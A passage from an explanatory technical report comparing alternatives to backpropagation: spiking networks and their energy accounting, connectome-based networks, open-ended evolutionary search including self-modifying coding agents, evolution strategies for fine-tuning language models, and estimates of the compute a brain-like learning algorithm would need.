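Spikes are a problem for backpropagation, which needs a slope at every unit. A small change in voltage usually doesn't change whether a unit fires, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and has no slope.

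Surrogate gradients avoid this problem. The network uses real spikes in the forward pass, but the backward pass replaces the spike's slope with that of a smooth curve. With a threshold of 1 and a voltage of V, a simple choice for the slope is 1 − |V − 1|, or zero where that would be negative. A silent unit with a voltage of 0.75 then has a slope of 0.75 instead of 0, so training can strengthen the connections that would have made it fire.

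The rest of the training is ordinary deep learning. Backpropagation treats each time step like another layer and carries the error back through all of them. The computer has to store every unit's state at every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps, as *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) points out. Local learning rules such as e-prop avoid that storage but produce less accurate networks.

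### The sixfold estimate and what it leaves out

Many papers on spiking networks estimate energy by counting operations instead of measuring it on a chip. They typically assume 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a multiplication and addition, and 0.9 for an addition alone. If a spiking network runs for four time steps and its units fire on 20% of them, each connection uses an estimated 4 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 picojoules, compared with 4.6 in an ordinary network, a 6.4-fold reduction.

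With four time steps, this method would show a saving for any spiking network. Even if every unit fired at every step, a connection would use only 3.6 picojoules, compared with 4.6 in a conventional network. The 4.6 figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, but engineers often quantize networks, storing the numbers with far fewer bits. The method also leaves out memory, and moving a number can take more energy than calculating with it.

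Shen and colleagues added memory to the estimate, at 3.12 picojoules per bit, and compared three transformers of the same size:

| Transformer | Computation | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 41.77 mJ | 1.39 mJ | 43.16 mJ |
| Ordinary, quantized | 16.34 mJ | 0.17 mJ | 16.51 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.57 mJ | 5.59 mJ | 17.16 mJ |

The spiking network uses the least energy for computation, but it has to update every unit's voltage in memory at each time step. Overall it uses 2.5 times less energy than the 32-bit network and 4% more than the quantized one.

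*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares more closely matched networks. A spiking unit can fire anywhere from 0 to T times over T time steps, so its spike count can represent T + 1 values. An ordinary unit needs only log₂(T + 1) bits to represent the same number of values, which is two bits for three steps and three bits for seven. The paper therefore pairs each spiking network with a quantized network that has the same layout and uses this number of bits.

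Their hardware model counts the energy used for arithmetic, fetching weights and moving signals between cores. Its figures for spikes come from Intel's Loihi, a brain-like chip whose cores keep weights and voltages in their own memory and send each other spikes as messages. Each message needs routing information, so sending a spike takes about 3 picojoules per bit, compared with 0.25 for a steady stream of ordinary data. With five time steps, a spiking network uses less energy than a non-spiking one only if its units fire on fewer than about 5.7% of the steps.

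Yan and colleagues then measured firing rates in real networks and entered them into the model. For the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10, neurons in the spiking version with three time steps fired on 5.5% of those steps, and the network used 1.3% less energy than its quantized twin. But both versions were only about 82% accurate. With seven steps, accuracy rose to 93%, the firing rate rose to 8.2%, and the spiking version used 2.24 times as much energy as its twin, even under the favourable assumption that the spiking chip could fetch each weight once and reuse it for every time step.

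Some estimates still favour spiking networks after including the energy used by memory. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) found that a spiking network moved slightly more data than an ordinary one but used less energy overall, because its computation needed 12.5 times less energy. However, that calculation also assumed that the ordinary network used 4.6 picojoules per operation, so a quantized baseline would reduce the saving. *Sustainable AI* (2025) adds that a fair baseline should include the savings ordinary chips already get from reusing weights and skipping multiplications by zero.

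The result also depends on the chip. Some brain-like chips compute inside the memory itself, which can make the energy used to move data negligible. In Yan and colleagues' model, a typical spiking network can use about half the energy of its non-spiking equivalent if most spikes stay within one core, but it loses this advantage when spikes have to travel further.

### Images, heartbeats and planning

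The most impressive image result comes from *QKFormer* (2024), whose spiking transformer with 65 million weights scored 85.65% on ImageNet at an estimated 113.64 millijoules per image. An ordinary vision transformer with 86 million weights scored 77.9% at 254.84 millijoules, more than twice the energy.

That baseline is weak. The ordinary vision transformer dates from 2020, and its score is barely above the 77.1% of the 50-layer network used as the baseline for Weight Mirror. QKFormer also has a different architecture, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from spikes. Shen and colleagues got only 73.88% when they trained QKFormer themselves, but they used a compact version and a training recipe that wasn't tuned for it.

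Shen and colleagues also examined what three other spiking transformers had learned. Replacing the weights that produce queries and keys with fixed random numbers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.35 points, and slightly raised it in one case. Cutting the convolutional layers at the front of the network from four to one lowered accuracy by 6 to 18 points. Most of these networks' ability therefore comes from convolution, which is also standard in ordinary image-recognition networks.

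Larger savings are possible when most of the input doesn't change. For example, a spiking chip does almost no computation when processing the feed from a camera in an empty corridor. The 2023 review of spiking networks cites energy reductions of up to a thousandfold, and attributes them largely to sparse spikes and to skipping static data.

A chip announced in July 2026 uses this principle. Its designers modelled it on the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and it responds only to unexpected events. Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control* reports that it needed only a 10,000th of the usual number of calculations. In simulated tests on heart recordings, it detected irregular heartbeats with 98% accuracy within a fifth of a beat, twice as fast as conventional AI.

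The 10,000-fold figure applies to a task with mostly routine input. An ordinary system could achieve some of the same saving by using a simple filter to turn on a neural network only when the signal looks unusual, so such a system would be the fairest baseline. A language model can skip less of its input, because users send it text they want processed.

Another brain-inspired system, from Graz University of Technology in Austria and Italy's National Research Council, plans sequences of actions. 刘 (2026), in *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法*, describes three mechanisms that it borrows from research on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation:

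- A cognitive map encodes how things relate to each other, which gives the system a sense of which direction leads towards a goal.
- Random activity generates possible futures, which the system evaluates as it goes instead of calculating a complete answer at the start.
- A compositional code breaks plans into parts that the system can reuse.

The researchers tested the system on finding routes in two dimensions, locating itself in an abstract space with more dimensions, and assembling and dismantling block structures. It can adapt to changes in these tasks without retraining. 刘 reports that it uses far less energy than deep networks or language models but gives no figure, so the size of the saving can't be assessed. The researchers see it as an alternative for particular uses, such as robots and self-driving cars with a limited energy supply, rather than as a replacement for language models.

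### Flourish and the fruit fly

Thomas Reardon, who created Internet Explorer and later worked on Meta's Neural Band, founded the startup Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Flourish wants to design new network architectures by studying how neurons connect, and doesn't plan to build chips, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was in talks in April 2026 to raise money at that valuation.

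The company claims that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that by more than tenfold (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The figure appears to compare power, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and 30 times that is 600 watts, about what one such card draws. If so, it doesn't show how much energy each needs to do the same work.

A second claim, that a fruit fly's neural network is ten times as efficient as a transformer, appears in InternetUA's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* (2026), a Ukrainian article on Flourish that draws on a Wired report. The article doesn't name the study or what it measured. The likely source is *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), which describes a network built from a fruit fly larva's brain as "nearly 10x better than any size transformer". That comparison was of accuracy on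 chess puzzles, not energy use.

Yu and colleagues used the larva's complete wiring diagram, or connectome, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They kept its connection strengths fixed and used gradient descent to train the input and output layers. After training on 10,000 games, the system solved 59% of the puzzles, which implies that the transformers solved about 6%.

The fly network's input included information about how the pieces move, which the transformers had to learn from the games. Its input layers represented the board as a graph, with links for the possible moves and labels for which were legal and which were captures. The chess experiments didn't include the closest baseline, which would keep the graph and replace the fly's wiring.

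A tenfold difference in accuracy also doesn't establish a tenfold gain in efficiency, which depends on how many games a transformer needs to reach 59%. The fly network improved only to 63% with a hundred times as many games, so its advantage over transformers may not last with more data.

Yu and colleagues did include a closer baseline for images, a network with fixed random connections in place of the fly's wiring. The fly network scored 98% on handwritten digits and 58% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97% and 52% for the random network. The fly's wiring may therefore help, but by far less than the chess result suggests.

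*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the wiring matters. The network used the connectome of an adult fly, with one trained number for each connection. It got 92.77% of new addition problems right, compared with 67.93% for networks with shuffled connections but the same number of connections at each neuron. However, a few lines of code can add perfectly, and the experiment didn't compare the fly's wiring with a transformer.

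A network can also perform well for reasons unrelated to its biological wiring. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs.

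## Open-ended evolution

The fly networks copy wiring that evolution produced, while other researchers want to copy evolution itself. Evolution needs only a way to make altered copies of existing solutions (variation) and a way to choose which of them to copy next (selection). Neither requires a gradient, so the method can work on programs, robot bodies, network designs and anything else that a computer can alter and test.

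Most evolutionary algorithms optimize towards a fixed goal. AlexNot's evolutionary search, for example, is finished once it finds programs that explain a puzzle. An open-ended search has no such stopping point. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things an observer finds both new and learnable. Television static doesn't qualify because an observer can't learn anything from it, even though it is always new. Neither does a list of even numbers, which is easy to learn but soon stops being new. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the idea comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the endless novelty of biological evolution in software.

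### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Selecting for progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Suppose a simulated robot has to find its way out of a maze with a dead end right beside the exit. If selection favours robots that finish close to the exit, it breeds robots that drive into the dead end and stay there. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008 to avoid this trap. It ignores the distance to the exit:

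1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which here means its final position.
2. Score the robot by the average distance from that position to the nearest ones that other robots have reached, now or earlier.
3. Save the most unusual positions in an archive.
4. Make altered copies of the highest-scoring robots and repeat.

Once many robots have ended up in the dead end, going there gets a low score, so the search spreads to the rest of the maze. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for selection by distance. But a maze has a limited number of places to end up. When possible behaviours are far more varied, a search for novelty alone can spend most of its time on useless ones.

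MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, combines novelty with quality by keeping the best solution of each kind. To find fast robots, a designer might choose height and weight as the features that define a kind, and divide each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells:

1. Test some random robots and put each in the cell for its height and weight.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its robot.
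3. Measure the copy's speed, height and weight.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or contains a slower robot, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.

A slow, tall robot survives because it competes only with others of its size, and its descendants may include the fastest short robot. However, the designer has to choose the features in advance and keep them few, because a grid with ten features instead of two would have ten billion cells.

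### How POET invents its own problems

In both methods, the problem stays the same. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, evolves problems and solvers together. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley built it at Uber in 2019. Its problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and its solvers are small networks that control a two-legged walker. It starts with one walker on nearly flat ground:

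1. **Create courses.** Alter the courses whose walkers are doing well. Keep a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and prefer those least like earlier courses.
2. **Train.** Improve each walker on its own course.
3. **Transfer.** Try walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
4. **Make room.** Drop the oldest courses when there are too many, and repeat.

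POET solved some hard courses only by using walkers that had first trained on other courses. New walkers that Wang and colleagues trained directly on the hard courses got stuck, for example by learning to stop in front of an obstacle. A curriculum that gradually raised the difficulty towards the target also failed on the hardest courses. Moving between courses also improved a walker that had learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee. POET moved a copy of it to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When the copy returned to the flat course, it walked upright and faster than before. More training on flat ground alone had not produced that gait.

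This shows that a useful stepping stone may not look like progress towards the final goal. However, POET represents each course with a handful of numbers, such as the width of the gaps, so it would eventually run out of new kinds of problems.

Clune proposed in 2019 to extend the approach to general intelligence. Most researchers, in his account, try to discover the components of intelligence one by one and plan to assemble them later. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn three things: the network's architecture, the algorithm by which it learns, and the environments in which it trains. POET is an early example of the third. Clune pointed out that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning, and that natural evolution has already produced general intelligence. The proposal would mainly save human research effort. It could require much more compute,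 because testing a candidate learning algorithm means training something with it.

### The cost of estimating a gradient by trial

POET trains its walkers with an evolution strategy, which estimates the gradient from random changes to the weights. The two-weight network from the start of the report shows why this can work. Raising w₁ by 0.1 gives a loss of 1.28 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 2.88, so the loss changes at a rate of (1.28 − 2.88)/0.2 = −8. The same test on w₂ gives −4. These rates match the ones from backpropagation but were found without a backward pass.

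Testing every weight separately would take too long in a large network, so an evolution strategy changes them all at once:

1. Make n copies of the network and add a small random vector, σε_i, to the weights of each.
2. Measure each copy's reward, R_i.
3. Convert the reward to Z_i, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average.
4. Update the original: new weights = old weights + (α/n) Σ Z_i ε_i, where α is the step size.

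Copies that did better than average pull the weights towards them, and the others push the weights away. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, divide the resulting update into signal and noise. When the reward changes linearly with the weights, the update moves an average distance of α along the true gradient. With d weights, it also moves about α√(d/n) in directions that have nothing to do with the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is therefore about

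α / √(α² + α²d/n) = √(n/(n + d)).

With 10,000 samples and a billion weights, the cosine is 0.003. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 330 million samples per update.

If a wrong move does equal harm in every direction, the maximum gain from one update is proportional to the square of the cosine, or n/(n + d). In this example, that is 1/100,000 of the gain from an exact gradient. Matching one forward and one backward pass of backpropagation would therefore take 100,000 updates of 10,000 samples each, or a billion forward passes. This is about one pass per weight, no better than changing each weight separately.

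### Fine-tuning billions of weights with 30 copies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion weights, although that calculation implies the method should be useless for language models. They used only 30 altered copies per update, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with millions of weights. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3.

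| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run, which makes the result more impressive. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found a smaller advantage. With a newer model of 4 billion weights, the evolution strategy scored 78.6% on Countdown, compared with 74.5% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. On three other tasks, the evolution strategy led by 1.5 to about 5 points.

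The likely explanation is that fine-tuning has a low effective dimension. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that adjusting a pretrained model in a small number of directions can work as well as adjusting all its weights. If only r directions affect the reward, random movement in the others does no harm. If the reward is also equally sensitive to each of those r directions, the share of the possible gain becomes n/(n + r). With 30 copies and 100 such directions, the share is 23%, however many weights the model has.

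Dailey and colleagues found evidence for this. In a model with 7 billion weights, the gain per update stopped growing at about 30 copies, even though the noise was still about 15,000 times the size of the signal. They also found that for most of training, nearly all the altered copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. The large changes damaged nearly every copy, but the less damaged copies still showed which directions were better. Smaller changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training was slower because random fluctuations in the score hid the differences between directions.

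*Hyper-ES* (2026) disputes that searching all the weights works. It argues that the resulting updates are ineffective and unstable in large models because they are almost perpendicular to the useful direction, and it recommends searching a smaller space. The disagreement is about whether the perpendicular movement does harm, and Hoy and colleagues' results suggest that it does some, since directions that don't matter for one task can matter for others. Their evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did. After the model was trained on four tasks in a row, its score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO-trained model's had risen to 78.3%.

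The number of copies needed also depends on the model and the reward. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion weights needed at least 32 copies to keep improving, while larger models were less sensitive to the number. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single pair of copies can be enough when the reward is finely graded, but a reward that only marks answers right or wrong often requires about 30.

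All of these models were already pretrained, and Gan and Isola (2026) show in *Neural Thickets* how much that matters. They made 5,000 randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, kept the 50 best and had them vote on each answer. With equal training compute, this method was competitive with reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, but each answer took 50 times as much compute and part of the gain came from better formatting. Random changes helped more often in larger models and extremely rarely in untrained networks, so the method depended on backpropagation to find a good starting point first.

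### A million variations at once

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest attempt to use evolution for pretraining. Its method, EGGROLL, uses less computation for each random change to the model. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and an ordinary evolution strategy needs a random number for each. EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 numbers, A and B, and changes the weight that connects output i to input j by an amount proportional to A_i × B_j. It therefore needs only 8,192 random numbers, about 2,000 times fewer. All the copies of the model can also share the main matrix multiplication, with a small correction for each. With large populations, EGGROLL trained models with billions of weights about a hundred times faster than an ordinary evolution strategy.

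Such simple changes can still explore enough, because the average of many can point in any direction. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that the simple changes add only 0.098% to the sampling variance in layers 4,096 units wide.

Sarkar and colleagues used evolution to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 copies of the model per update. The model stores its weights as 8-bit integers, which backpropagation can't easily adjust. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size. But the evolution run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was trained with basic gradient descent instead of the stronger optimizers developers normally use. The experiment suggests that evolution can get more out of limited data by using more compute,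 rather than saving it.

EGGROLL did better at fine-tuning. On the same graphics card and in the same time, it brought a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35% on Countdown, while GRPO reached 23%. EGGROLL needs no memory for a backward pass, so it could generate 1,024 answers in parallel, while GRPO generated 64. The model was a recurrent network, which suits EGGROLL. On Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally well.

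### Language models that propose the changes

Random changes to a program usually break it. A language model can propose changes that make sense, so a search needs far fewer candidates. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A person supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models rewrite some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best go back into a database. To keep the programs varied, the system uses MAP-Elites or separate populations called islands, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

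AlphaEvolve looked for ways to multiply matrices of 54 sizes with fewer multiplications. It matched the best known result for 38 sizes and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). For four-by-four matrices of complex numbers, it found a method that needs 48 multiplications instead of 49. Google Cloud says that AlphaEvolve's scheduling method recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and that a faster component cut training time for Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but if training compute needs fall sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 1% saving equals about two days of progress at that rate.

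ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, tries to reduce the number of evaluations in three ways (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). It balances strong parent programs against ones it has rarely tried, rejects proposals too similar to existing programs, and shifts work towards whichever language model has produced the largest improvements. One test was to fit 26 circles into a square while making the sum of their radii as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution within 150 evaluations, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands.

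An evaluation count leaves out part of the work, because the models also write proposals that the system rejects before testing, judge novelty and summarize what has worked. A single evaluation can also require many model calls. When ShinkaEvolve searched for better ways to prompt a model on competition mathematics, it tested each candidate three times on 30 problems, with up to ten model calls per attempt, or up to 900 calls per evaluation.

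The Darwin Gödel Machine applies evolution to the agent that does the programming. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the software around it. In each round, an agent edits its own software to make a new agent, which the system tests on a coding benchmark. Every agent that can still edit code goes into an archive.

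An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children).

An agent that scores 50% and already has nine children gets a selection weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that scores 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be selected. This lets the search continue through weaker agents, and the line that led to the best agent included two drops in performance.

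After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. They also transferred to another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% on SWE-bench with the original software and 59.5% with the improved version. The best closed systems of the time still scored higher than the evolved agent.

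The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse, but they cost only about $10,000 each, so the comparison doesn't show which design is best for a given budget. Most of the money probably went to testing, since evaluating one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Zhang and colleagues limited the expense by trying each agent on ten tasks first.

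Later systems changed how the search chooses and makes its variations:

- *Huxley-Gödel Machine* judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that scores well isn't always good at improving itself. It outperformed earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot.
- Hyperagents, a 2026 system from Zhang and colleagues' line of work, can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports gains in several domains.
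- *CodeEvolve* (2025) beat ShinkaEvolve and a public version of AlphaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets.
- TTT-Discover adapts the language model's weights to the problem during the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains. The proposals can therefore improve along with the programs.

### Fewer evaluations or less compute

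As with other hybrids, the total compute of these systems includes the language model's pretraining. Suppose blind evolution needs a million tests to solve a problem, evolution guided by a language model needs 150, and each test takes 10^13 operations. The language model then saves about 10^19 operations per problem. If its pretraining took 10^25 operations, it would have to guide about a million such searches to save that many, even if generating its proposals took no compute.

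Comparing ShinkaEvolve with AlphaEvolve avoids this problem, because both use pretrained models. But such systems also depend on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A search that needs a person to write its evaluator is also less open-ended than POET, which generates its own problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an open-ended archive, but its benchmark stays the same.

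### The computation behind natural evolution

Natural evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence without a designer. In a 2020 report on forecasting advanced AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that animals' nervous systems have performed about 10^41 operations since neurons first appeared. Spread over a billion years, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations a second across all the animals alive at any time. The total is 10^16 times the 10^25 operations used to train a leading model of 2025. Artificial evolution could not save compute if it had to repeat all of this.

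The usual reply is that a guided search need not repeat evolution's computation. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and most of the 10^41 operations took place in animals that were not becoming more intelligent. Mutations were undirected, and an animal's lifetime of experience affected selection only through its number of surviving offspring. Engineers can start from designs that already work, select directly for learning ability, stop bad candidates early and use gradients within each lifetime.

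Cotra's figure could also be too low. It includes only the activity of nervous systems, but an artificial evolution would also have to simulate an environment. Intelligent observers would find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence even if that outcome was extremely unlikely, so one success doesn't show how much computation a typical attempt would need.

The experiments with language models support part of the reply, since 80 well-chosen variations improved a coding agent that blind mutation would almost certainly have broken. But those variations changed only the software around a fixed model. Testing a new way to learn would take more computation, because each candidate has to train something. If each test took 10^20 operations, 10^25 operations would be enough for 100,000 candidates. Blind evolution would probably achieve little with so few, while a well-guided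 search might need only a small fraction of them. The best guides available are language models that learned from human work, and they may be least reliable when proposing learning methods unlike any people have tried.

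## The argument for a thousandfold saving in training compute

Cotra estimates that evolution took about 10^41 operations to produce human intelligence. A child learns to talk, reason and work within about twenty years. If a computer could run the child's learning algorithm, its developers would need only enough compute for those twenty years of learning. Building on this idea in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to reach human-level ability, starting from random settings, with a thousandth of the compute that language models needed in 2022. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough.

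### Four steps from the cortex to a graphics card

The argument goes as follows:

1. Human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm that is simple enough for the genome to specify. Byrnes places it in the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units and, in his view, starts out with random connections.
2. Nobody has worked out this algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations built on them are toys.
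3. Language models lack it. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, and their developers make up for the rest with compute and engineering.
4. Someone will eventually find the algorithm, and ordinary chips will be able to run it cheaply.

The size of the genome supports the first step. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only part of that concerns the brain. That is too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. People with the same brain design also invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which existed on the African savannah, so the algorithm must be very general.

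An algorithm can be short and still be hard to find. A random password of 100 bits fits in 13 bytes, but guessing it could take 10^30 tries. Byrnes accepts that the search may be long. He guesses that the new paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, with little confidence in either number.

### How much computation a brain does

The estimate of one graphics card comes from an earlier essay by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). It starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied three numbers: the brain's synapses (10^14 to 10^15), the spikes that reach each one per second (0.1 to 1), and the operations needed to represent each spike's effect (1 to 100). The result is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. Byrnes prefers the lower values and settles on 10^14 as an upper limit. An RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, can do about 8 × 10^13 operations a second.

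Byrnes considers even 10^14 generous, because a program can do the same job as the brain without imitating every neuron. He compares this to emulating the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing its hardware exactly required a 3,000-megahertz PC, but rougher emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that understanding the brain's algorithm would give a similar saving of perhaps a hundredfold, though he doesn't justify the number. The emulator's programmers also had the big advantage of knowing what the console was supposed to do.

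The baseline for the thousandfold claim is GPT-4. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train it, so the new system would need about 2 × 10^22. At 10^14 operations a second, one card would take 6.3 years. Byrnes says that training on one card might take "many months", which implies a larger saving. In 290 days, for example, the card would do 2.5 × 10^21 operations, or 1/8,000 of GPT-4's total.

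The claim that a card can run a mind is separate from the claim that it can train one. A card that runs the algorithm only as fast as a brain does would need twenty years to complete a twenty-year upbringing. To finish in 290 days, it would have to run 25 times faster. If the hundredfold saving is real, it could finish in 73 days.

The table compares several estimates. Except for Byrnes's headline claim and Cannell's figures, which the next part explains, each multiplies a rate of computation by twenty years:

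| Estimate | Training operations | Compared with GPT-4 | Time on one gaming card | Data-centre cards needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with the hundredfold saving | 6 × 10^20 | 1/32,000 | 73 days | Less than 1 |
| Byrnes, headline claim | 2 × 10^22 | 1/1,000 | 6.3 years | 8 |
| Byrnes, upper limit for the brain | 6 × 10^22 | 1/320 | 20 years | 24 |
| Carlsmith, middle of the range | 6 × 10^23 | 1/32 | 200 years | 240 |
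| Cannell, low | 10^24 | 1/20 | 320 years | 390 |
| Cannell, high | 10^26 | 5 times as much | 32,000 years | 39,000 |

These figures assume 10^14 operations a second for the gaming card and 10^15 for a data-centre card, with no time lost. Real training runs often lose more than half their time, though the gaming card can run several times faster using less precise arithmetic.

Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s, a common data-centre card, and to finish in a couple of weeks. Ten such cards would take 23 days to perform 2 × 10^22 operations, so his forecast roughly fits the thousandfold claim.

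The baseline is also four years old. At the sixfold yearly rate given earlier, ordinary progress would have cut the compute needed for GPT-4's abilities about 1,300-fold by the end of 2026, so a thousandfold saving on GPT-4 is no longer surprising in itself. The radical part of the forecast is that so little compute would be enough for human-level ability, which GPT-4 didn't have.

An estimate of the brain's speed also leaves out the computation needed to find the right software. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, which presents Carlsmith's work, points out that training is how developers turn computation and data into software they couldn't write themselves. Byrnes notes that raising an engineer to age 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work, whereas one projection from language models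 put the same ratio at several hundred million. He has no good explanation for the difference beyond the algorithms being different.

### Cannell's estimate and the limits of the brain

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience and graphics-card software, starts from nearly the same figures but reaches a very different total in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He also estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second, but these operations are sparse, meaning that most connections are idle at any moment. Graphics cards work best when they multiply whole matrices, including the zeros, so Cannell estimates that a card would need about 10^16 operations a second to do the same work. For 32 years of operation, and after allowing for differences in memory, he estimates a total of 10^24 to 10^26 operations.

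Most of the disagreement is therefore about how well the brain's algorithm would suit a graphics card. Cannell multiplies 10^14 by a hundred, assuming the chip is a poor match, while Byrnes divides it by a hundred, assuming a good programmer could take shortcuts. These assumptions account for a 10,000-fold difference, and nobody can test either until someone knows the algorithm.

Memory makes a similar difference. The gaming card can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, or only about one bit for every thousand synapses. The card could read that much 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the card's own memory can hold, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. Cannell's figure is 10,000 gigabytes, which would take ten seconds to read once. AI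 Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* recommends measuring how fast a brain moves signals between its parts, because that gives a fairly independent check on estimates of the brain's computation.

Cannell also argues that the brain is close to the practical physical limits for a machine of its kind. Byrnes's argument could still hold if this is true, because it requires a computer only to match the brain. The physical argument is also mostly about hardware. Cannell's longer essay, *Brain Efficiency*, distinguishes efficiency in energy, space, speed, circuits, data and software, but doesn't directly address software efficiency.

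Cannell separately argues that evolution reached similar solutions in several distant lineages, and that AI researchers have since rediscovered them as neural networks. A general software method that is thousands of times better and runs well on existing chips would therefore have to be very unlike anything evolution or researchers have found. This makes a sudden leap less likely, but the argument depends on the claim that today's networks already use the brain's solution, which Byrnes denies.

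### What evolution may already have learned

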